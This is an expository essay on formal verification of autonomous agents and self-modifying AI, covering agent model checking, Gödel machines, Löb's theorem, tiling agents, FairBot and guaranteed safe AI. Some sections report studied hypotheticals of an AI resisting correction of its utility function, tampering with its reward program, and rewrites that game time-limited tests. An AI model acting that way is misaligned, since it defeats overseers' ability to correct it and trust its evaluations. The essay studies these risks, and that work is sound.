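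In Jackson's scheme, the three premises belong to E. If the person crawls from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched, the robot may visit all nine squares and leave without finding them. The sensor may also miss somebody under rubble. Fisher and colleagues say such a case "does not make the autonomous system incorrect", since the robot made the best decision it could with its information. They are right about the decision guarantee, but the robot still hasn't met the requirement to find the person.

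### Joining a line of vehicles

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) is a larger study that combines results from two model checkers. In a *platoon*, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically. The researchers wrote agents that let vehicles join and leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen position to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres, and then sends its agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand, and the agent switches on automatic speed control and later automatic steering.

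AJPF took around 12 hours to verify that if a vehicle never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts to join. AJPF couldn't handle time limits and was too slow to check several agents together, so the researchers checked the platoon as a whole with a second model checker, Uppaal, which works on *timed automata*, simplified machines with clocks. For a leader and three followers, Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the vehicle that must make room has already done so.

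The researchers simplified a different part of the system for each tool. For AJPF, they kept the agent's real code but used models of the vehicle and the radio link that had no clocks. These models could do everything the timed versions could do and more, so any rule that the agent keeps with them also holds with the timed versions. For Uppaal, they kept the clocks but replaced each agent's code with an automaton that had the same inputs and outputs. Kamali and colleagues proved that a system with both the real code and the clocks has the properties verified with each tool. Their proof works because each property about beliefs concerns a single agent, no property mixes beliefs with times, and the agents' own reasoning takes no time in the model.

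People want to know whether a vehicle ever starts to join before there is room for it. Answering that from the two results requires one more premise, that a vehicle believes it has the leader's agreement only if the leader sent it. A forged or corrupted message could make this false. The vehicles and the radio link in the theorem are also automata that the researchers built by hand. And the verified code lacks a procedure for delayed messages, which a platoon on a real motorway would need, because adding one made the agent too large for AJPF to verify any property.

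The 2016 study assumed that vehicles change lanes safely. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) replaced this assumption with a model of space. Each vehicle *reserves* the road it occupies plus its braking distance, and *claims* the space it wants to enter, much as a driver signals before changing lane. It may turn a claim into a reservation only if no other vehicle has reserved or claimed the same space. The agents needed only minor changes, so the earlier results about their decisions carried over. The new model still assumes that a vehicle can stop within the road it reserves, which is false if its brakes are worn.

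Dennis describes a more general way to combine results, in which each part of a system has a contract. If the part receives an input and the contract's assumptions hold, the part must eventually produce an output that satisfies the contract's guarantee. Researchers then use logic to combine the contracts, for example to show that a rescue rover with a low battery will head for its charger if a route exists. In the rover study, the contract for the agent that chooses the rover's goals covered any set of positions, but the researchers had checked the agent only for particular positions.

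### Why the guarantee stops at the agent's choices

Dennis and colleagues regard exhaustive verification of a machine together with its surroundings as impossible, because the world is continuous and unpredictable. Engineers have to simplify it, but a coarse simplification may be far from reality and a detailed one may be too complicated to analyse. They also worry that if the machine and its surroundings are combined in one large executable model, the assumptions will be hidden in the code, where users and even the modellers may not notice them. In the rescue example, the assumptions are written out in three sentences, so anyone can dispute them.

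The group also uses proofs about motion. For one cruise-control agent, they took the safe-distance rule from researchers who had already proved that cars obeying it do not collide. They then used AJPF to show that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The combined argument holds only if some component correctly computes whether the distance is safe.

Their other reason is a comparison with people, since the agent often takes over from a human pilot or operator. Fisher and colleagues point out that we call people's behaviour safe if they consider the information they have and competently make the safest choice. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information and controls will try to keep it safe, and they rarely examine the pilot's choices any further. Engineers can, however, examine an agent's choices. The researchers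 translated three of the British rules for pilots into formulas and verified them for an unmanned aircraft. The rule that aircraft approaching head-on must turn right became the property that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes its own direction is to the right.

Fisher and colleagues also want to separate accidents from deliberate harm. If a robot causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, they call the agent "innocent", but not if it knew of the danger and went ahead. Sifakis (2026) similarly argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that whether we can trust an agent depends on both its behaviour and how it uses its knowledge to make decisions.

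The comparison with a pilot is less reassuring than it might seem, because we also expect pilots to see well and to look out of the window. Investigators would blame a pilot who never looked, even if every decision fitted what the pilot believed. Fisher and colleagues treat checking the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate task, which their article leaves to other methods. The value of a proof also depends on which beliefs the agent can have. It is easy to prove that a car that can't form beliefs about ice will never knowingly drive onto it, but the proof doesn't make the passengers any safer.

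The agent is also only part of the decision procedure. In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser 2014), Fisher said that people can still read an agent's rules when there are many of them, but that the proof techniques scale less well, so his group keeps the agent as small as possible. Separate modules below the agent work out the plans, and the agent chooses among them. AJPF can then show that the agent never picks a route it believes to be dangerous, but it can't show that the planner offered a good one. Engineers can place such an agent above learned parts in the same way.

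The results so far are also all-or-nothing, although no sensor is perfect. Dennis and colleagues would like theorems that allow for errors, such as one showing that an agent whose sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time will, in 97% of cases, never believe that it is in a bad state. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) develops a probabilistic version of the monitor's formulas.

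All these checks apply to plans a programmer wrote in advance. If an agent learns a new plan, it is no longer the program that AJPF checked. Dennis and colleagues suggest building the verification techniques into the agent's own reasoning, so that it could test whether a new plan breaks its safety constraints.

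## Proving that an agent follows its criterion and keeps it when it rewrites itself

Dennis and colleagues suggest that an agent check its own changes, but it may have to get the check right many times. Suppose that a program rewrites part of its code a million times, and that each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its criterion. The probability that no rewrite damages the criterion is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one does is about 63%. The damaged program then has no reason to repair itself, because it judges later rewrites by the damaged criterion.

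To bring the total risk to 1%, the chance of failure per rewrite would have to be about one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky wanted proofs because testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

### Are long proofs as reliable as short ones?

In the 2005 message that MIRI later quoted, Yudkowsky defended long proofs by arguing that extra steps add "no independent sources of failure" if the formal system is consistent. He is right about deduction, as long as a machine checks the proof. A person who makes an unnoticed error in one step out of a thousand will get a ten-step proof right 99% of the time and a ten-thousand-step proof almost never. Even short proofs can contain unnoticed errors. MIRI cites a four-page security proof from 2007 with an error that came to light only when other researchers broke the scheme two years later. A proof checker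 applies the same few rules at every step. It may contain a bug, but that is a single source of error however long the proof is.

Someone still has to find the proof. Yudkowsky noted that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided, even if it ran for the age of the universe, and that engineers do it by choosing the intermediate steps themselves. He hoped that an AI would be at least as good at this as a human mathematician.

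A consistent system can still prove false statements. In a system containing ordinary arithmetic, consistency does guarantee that theorems of the form "this program never does X" are true. If the program did X after some number of steps, the system could also prove that by following the steps, and would then contradict itself. But a false claim about a corridor or a brake may not lead to a contradiction.

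The argument also works only for premises that the rewrites share. If every proof relies on the same description of the processor, and that description has a 1% chance of being wrong, it creates the same 1% risk for a million rewrites as for one. But if each rewrite depends on a new fact, such as a fresh measurement or the design of a replacement chip, and each fact independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false over a million rewrites is again 63%. A shared premise can also stop being true, as the premise about the lift's stopping distance did when its brake wore out.

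MIRI summed up its position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof an AI definitely won't work. The calculation doesn't support a claim as strong as the second one, because an agent might make only a few large rewrites, or keep an old copy of itself that can undo a bad one.

### The Gödel machine

Two years before Yudkowsky's message, *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The program may rewrite both parts.

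Its criterion is a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. A reward is a number that reaches the machine as an input. The proof searcher starts with the rules of arithmetic and probability, a description of its own initial code, and axioms about four other things:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one cycle to the next.
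- **Rewards:** what computing and acting cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment, for example when a robot bumps into something.
- **Environment:** which inputs can follow which outputs. These axioms may be loose, allowing any computable probability distribution, or may describe a completely predictable world.
- **Utility:** the formula for u.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. It starts with a probability P(w) for each program w, and in phase i it runs every program with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. The instructions for building a proof only allow a program to add axioms, consequences of earlier lines, and readings of the machine's own memory.

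Observations enter the proofs through these readings. If a memory cell holds "1001" at a certain time, the machine may add that fact to a proof as a theorem, but the theorem is only about the memory. A delivery robot in front of a glass door could add the theorem that its camera input contained no surface, but it would need an environment axiom to get from that theorem to a claim about the corridor.

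The searcher is looking for a *target theorem*, a statement of the form

> u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t)

When it finds one, the machine checks that t has not yet passed, waits until t, and hands control to the new program. It doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should change its plans and leave now, and work out the exact route later.

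Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that, given consistent axioms and any utility function the machine can express formally, making the proven switch has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This is because keeping the present program means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every better rewrite the search would later find. The left-hand side likewise includes the value of whatever the new program will do to itself. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

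"Optimal" here means better than waiting, given the axioms and the initial searcher, not the best program possible. Consistency of the axioms is also too weak a condition if the theorem is meant to cover the rewards the machine will actually receive. To show that target theorems can have short proofs, Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever forever, and he remarks that in worlds like this the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Suppose the axioms describe such a lever, but the real one breaks after an hour. The axioms are consistent and the proof is valid, but the machine has deleted the code that might have detected the problem.

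So the target theorem concerns events outside the computer, but only through the rewards they cause and only if the environment axioms are true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proof-based agents have to assume arbitrary prior probabilities for their observations and for the reliability of their memory, so their proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That is a fair objection to the premises, but it doesn't affect theorems about what a piece of code computes. Schmidhuber concedes part of the objection, writing that because real hardware makes errors, a realistic version of the machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

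### What a proof requirement rejects

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limitation is unavoidable. The paper considers a *gate*, a program that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed rewrite. Suppose that a program succeeds if it outputs 1, and that the present program outputs 0. Someone can write a new program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a failure or reject an improvement, so no gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

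A check that accepts a rewrite only when there is a proof that it is an improvement will never accept a bad rewrite if its axioms are true, but it will reject infinitely many good ones. If the old program never produces an answer, the check needs a proof that the old program runs forever before it can confirm that the rewrite is better, and no proof system can prove this in every such case.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends this kind of result to safety. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a property will survive the next rewrite. The paper concludes that a system can't have both verifiable lasting safety and unrestricted self-modification. A Gödel machine restricts its self-modification by accepting only the rewrites it can prove things about, so it gives up some improvements instead of some safety.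 The paper adds that the result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

In practice, developers usually replace the proof with a test that has a time limit. Moser and colleagues show how a series of rewrites can pass such a test every time and still make the program worse. Here is their construction for ten tasks:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
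|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 rewrite | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 5 rewrites | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rewrite speeds up one correct answer and spoils another that the test could not detect. A gate could prove that the test score rises with each rewrite. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

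### Löb's theorem

A different difficulty arises when an agent tries to prove that its successor's proofs can be relied on. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and write Prov(P) for the statement "T has a proof of P". One would like T to be able to show that

> Prov(P) → P

or in words, "if I can prove P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that T can show this only for statements P that it can already prove.

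The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, which Gödel's methods make it possible to construct:

> L ↔ (Prov(L) → P)

1. Suppose that T has a proof of L. Then T can also prove Prov(L), by exhibiting that proof. L states that Prov(L) implies P, so T can prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, and so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(P).
2. If T also proves Prov(P) → P, it can join the two and prove Prov(L) → P.
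3. But that is just what L states, so T has proved L.
4. Having proved L, T can prove Prov(L), and step 2 then gives P.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic, in logics of an agent's beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief give "the agent believes" the same properties that the derivation of Löb's theorem needs from "T proves". These logics become inconsistent if we add sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs and assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. That assumption amounts to Prov(P) → P with a contradiction for P, so we can derive the contradiction by Löb's theorem. AJPF avoids the problem because its formulas can attribute only simple beliefs to an agent, not beliefs about its own beliefs.

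### An agent that builds its successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew the consequence for self-modification in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same T. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove the following about any action b:

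> If the successor does b, then T has a proof that b is safe.

The agent needs to prove that if the successor does b, then b is safe. The missing step is Prov(b is safe) → b is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this step only for actions it can already prove safe by itself. If T contained the step as an axiom for every action, T would also prove that the delivery robot can safely drive down the stairs.

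To work through the successor's actions one at a time, the agent would have to know in advance what the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with their *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires an agent to establish trust in its successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. If the agent could predict every action, the successor would hardly be more capable than the agent. This more abstract reasoning about a successor is called *Vingean reflection*.

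An agent can easily trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axiom about T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+100 can trust a successor that reasons in T+99. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and after a hundred generations the line reaches T and has to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that *tile*, meaning that each can approve a successor of the same design, as a floor tile fits against another of the same shape.

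People who trust T can conclude that the successor will act only on true theorems, but the agent can't reach that conclusion with T alone. If it acts only on proof, it will therefore refuse to build a good successor. A Gödel machine meets the same obstacle if it tries to prove that a new proof searcher will make only good rewrites. It may still be able to justify a faster version of its present searcher, because it can compare two programs that find the same proofs without knowing that the proofs' conclusions are true.

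### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which an endless line of agents can each justify building the next, and none falls below a fixed strength, but both have drawbacks. In one, each agent's proof system trusts the next as long as a certain number isn't the code of a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. The systems can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers. The first system also proves that set theory is inconsistent, which mathematicians have no reason to believe. The other construction uses an unspecified number k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1. We can make k as large as we like from outside, but it is unclear what an agent should take k to mean.

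Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act. A machine that rewrites itself could, for instance, be allowed to improve how it searches for proofs but not the code that checks a finished proof and acts on it. This removes the obstacle, because anyone who has an actual proof in T that b is safe can derive that b is safe, even though they cannot derive the general principle. The fixed gatekeeper of Ciliberto and colleagues works in much the same way. The disadvantage is that every action has to pass through a component that never improves.

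Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem that holds for reasoners that consider only proofs up to a certain length. This version can even be useful. Suppose two copies of a program each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. By the bounded theorem, both searches succeed if the length limit is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead weakens the logic, and offers two logics of knowledge and belief in which the derivation of Löb's theorem fails.

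The tiling constructions can prove a claim about the world, because "safe" can refer to what happens in a corridor, but T then has to include axioms about corridors. If one of them is that the camera detects every obstacle, each successor inherits it. The millionth robot, like the first, will prove that its path is safe and drive into a glass door the camera missed.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

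Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They say a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

Ordinary maximisers can have a motive to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor will toss a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has come up heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that reconsiders at that point will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. *Updateless* agents, which Demski and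 colleagues study, choose the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so they don't need the rewrite.

Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. They assume that the environment is *fair*, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For every plan that includes rewriting, there is then another plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has decided everything in advance and there is no later self to trust.

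Their main theorem concerns an agent that makes each choice when the occasion arises. Suppose that it could rewrite itself now so that it will later take some fixed action. The argument has three steps:

1. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as making the matching outward move now and taking the fixed action later without a rewrite.
2. That can't be worth more than the best available combination of a move now and an action later.
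3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this best combination by choosing its move now and leaving the later choice to its usual rule.

Therefore the agent doesn't strictly prefer the rewrite. It only has to know that it will use the same rule later, not what it will do, so the theorem partly satisfies the Vingean principle.

The third step needs strong assumptions. One rules out cases where the agent's own choices fail to coordinate. In one such case, an agent presses a red or green button twice, without remembering the first press, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is red, it will press red, although two greens would pay more. Another assumption limits each rewrite to a single later choice. The most demanding is that the agent already values its later choice as highly as it would if it knew the best choice. Demski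 and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, then no rewrite looks more than ε better to it than staying as it is. The agent stops wanting rewrites altogether only if this error shrinks towards zero for all possible rewrites at once as the agent learns.

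Demski and colleagues state that the probabilities in their theorems are the agent's beliefs, not facts about its situation. An agent that badly misjudges the world can therefore meet every condition and be content with its bad choices. The theorems also cover only the agent's motives, not the risk that it breaks its code by mistake while trying to improve it, which was the risk in the calculation with a million rewrites.

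*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder and the builder may not fully understand its own goals. For self-improving language models, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with a weaker standard, approximate trust over a limited period.

### When an agent prefers to keep its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

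Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers that typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose it expects to win 60% of its games if it leaves the function alone, but only 10% if it types the command, because it would no longer care which moves it makes. They distinguish three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but predicts the future as if its way of playing could not change. A *realistic* agent uses its present function and accounts for how its later self would play.

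| Agent | Value per game if it keeps its function | Value per game if it replaces it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent has no reason to change, but it might damage itself by accident because it is indifferent between the options. Only realistic agents behave as Omohundro expected. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts by choosing actions optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Adopting a version that would act worse after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt that version.

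Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. Such an agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but the rewrite won't make its actions worse by its original standard.

The theorem applies to an ideal agent that finds the best option without error and knows exactly what each modification would do to it. It also requires that modifications do not affect the observations the agent expects from its environment. It covers only situations the agent can reach through its own choices. A later version might act badly in other situations, but this shouldn't matter if they never arise.

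The theorem guarantees high expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs about events outside the computer, and these beliefs may be wrong. The realistic agent might even make them worse. Exploring the world usually lowers utility in the short run, so an agent designed to explore may rewrite itself to stop, and then never discover its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues also note that the chess agent could tamper with the chess program that sends the reward, without changing its own utility function. The theorem also doesn't help if the designers chose the wrong utility function. A realistic agent would then resist their attempts to correct the function, for the same reason that it refuses to type the command.

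It is still unclear how much of this applies to current systems. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the theorems on goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. It cites experiments in which measures of alignment shifted over a limited sequence of updates. Nobody yet knows what happens over longer sequences in which a language model also revises the process that improves it.

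## Proofs that include a model of the environment

Theorems about an agent's motives hold whether or not its beliefs are true, so they can't establish what will happen in its environment. An outcome guarantee also needs a description of that environment. Goertzel's example of simulated people on the AI's own computer suggested that such a proof is possible if the prover can describe everything that matters. Game theorists and logicians have studied a simple case, in which a program's environment is one other program.

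### Programs that read each other's source code

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 2, and the cooperator gets less than 1. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get only 1 point each.

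Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a term from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For example, both players could submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, neither ever finishes.

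*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looks equally possible. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for agents that build successors. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Prov(A) now means that Peano Arithmetic has a proof of A.

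1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so Prov(A) → B. Likewise, Prov(B) → A. Peano Arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part. So Prov(A and B) implies both Prov(A) and Prov(B), and by step 1 these imply A and B.
3. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove Prov(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, it can then prove "A and B".
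4. Since that proof exists, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. It depends on FairBot searching for a proof that its opponent cooperates. By the same argument, two programs that each defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect.

If the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, a result that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also states. A program that replaces one of them gets 2 points if the remaining FairBot cooperates, because the replacement must then have cooperated too, and at most 1 point if the remaining FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues note that the two FairBots need not be copies and can even be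 in different programming languages.

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with every program, although it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. But no program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

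The FairBot theorem is an outcome guarantee. In Jackson's scheme, the environment assertion E consists of the opponent's code and the rules of the game, and the proof establishes both players' moves and scores. The proof searches might take impossibly long. The setting is also artificial, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Suppose an opponent hands over FairBot's code but actually runs a program that always defects. FairBot finds a valid proof that the code it received cooperates, so it cooperates and gets the lowest score. The proof is correct but relies on a false statement in E, as in the example of the lift's worn brake.

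### Guaranteed safe AI

An office corridor has no source code, so anyone who wants an outcome guarantee for a delivery robot has to write a model of the corridor. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

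Their world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It belongs to the people doing the proof, so it is an environment model in the sense used here, and the AI may have quite different beliefs. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, which makes it a formal version of Jackson's requirement. The verifier works out how well the AI meets the safety specification in the model, and produces evidence that other people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues write the parts as functions:

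| Part | What it takes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | The observations and actions so far | A probability for each possible next action |
| World model m | The present state and an action | A set of probability distributions over the next state and observation |
| Safety specification ψ | π and m | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Verifier V | π and m | The value of ψ(π, m), or a range that contains it |

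The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within permitted limits. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set these limits by collective deliberation. The model must also cover every possible future effect relevant to the safety specification.

The world model gives a *set* of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. Engineers may know from measurements how often a camera fails, but not how often someone will walk in front of it. They can give a range for the unknown probability, and the verifier has to check every value in that range.

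Suppose the delivery robot passes a staff-room door 1,000 times. In the engineers' model, the probability that somebody steps out in front of the robot on each trip is between 0 and 1/100. When that happens, the camera misses the person with a probability of at most 1/10,000. If the camera detects the person, the robot stops in time. The safety specification requires the probability of hitting anyone in 1,000 trips to be at most 0.2%. The verifier takes the worst case the model allows, which is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million per trip. Over 1,000 trips, the probability of a collision is at most 0.1%, so the robot meets the specification.

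But the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If an AI provably meets its safety specification in the model for n steps, it will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 involves something the engineers' model excludes, such as a sheet of glass propped against the wall. The probability that the model is right for all 1,000 trips is then 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%. The probability of a collision could be as high as 9.5% + 0.1% = 9.6%.

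Almost all of that risk comes from ε, which the verifier can't calculate. To reduce the model's share to 0.1%, ε would have to be about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about three million trips without a surprise.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have audited rank higher, and models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no model, because the proof covers every possible world. The delivery robot's two-line decision guarantee, which doesn't mention collisions, belongs at this level.

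The examples differ greatly in how much of the world the model has to cover. For translating a program from one language to another, the model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, so the task is almost as self-contained as a game between two FairBots. An AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate is at the other extreme, because it would need far more dependable climate models than scientists have.

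### The claim that only proof is enough

A year earlier, Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro had made stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker that covers all of standard mathematics has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore rely on a proof even if it came from an AI they didn't trust.

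In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI systems turn these into ordinary programs that carry proofs of their own compliance. Powerful hardware would run only such programs. They apply this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to design, manufacture and spread a deadly virus. With provably safe systems, design software would produce only molecules provably safe for humans. DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, so the attack would fail at every stage.

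The argument about impossibility works only if the proof's premises are true. Suppose someone proves that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, assuming nobody rewires it. A person who rewires it may still be able to make smallpox. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend the proofs to the hardware, but that requires premises about the hardware. They also assert that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. This is often true of digital systems. But a proof that a molecule is safe for humans needs a model of human bodies, and a proof that an AI can't manipulate voters would need a model of voters.

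They make a better case that proofs would be valuable. Testers who find no flaw in a system may not have looked in the right place, and an intelligent attacker will keep looking. But this doesn't show that anyone can produce a proof.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson disputes both proposals in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any symbolic model of a complicated physical system will be simplified and uncertain. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or about possible transistor failures on the way. Dickson thinks formal models can provide rough estimates of failure rates, but not guarantees.

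Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 proposal, grants that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). A model in which the temperature is only assumed to stay below 50 degrees is right whether the real temperature is 20 or 49. A model that includes everything the real system might do is a *sound overapproximation*, and anything that holds for every possibility in it also holds in reality. The staff-room model is a sound overapproximation if people step out on no more than one trip in 100 and its other assumptions hold.

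This is a good answer to the objection that models are always simplified. But the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees still needs evidence, just as an exact prediction would. Engineers can make a model more likely to be true by allowing more possibilities, but they can then prove less with it. If the model of the corridor allows anyone to run in at any speed at any moment, it is probably sound, but the robot may be able to meet its safety specification only by staying out of the corridor.

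Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes this complaint in a comment under Ammann's post. He doesn't believe that sound approximations can be both feasible and useful, and asks for a demonstration. He also argues that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. That argument is weaker, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check some of its conditions. The cruise-control agent's monitor did this when it reported a driver who broke the researchers' assumptions.

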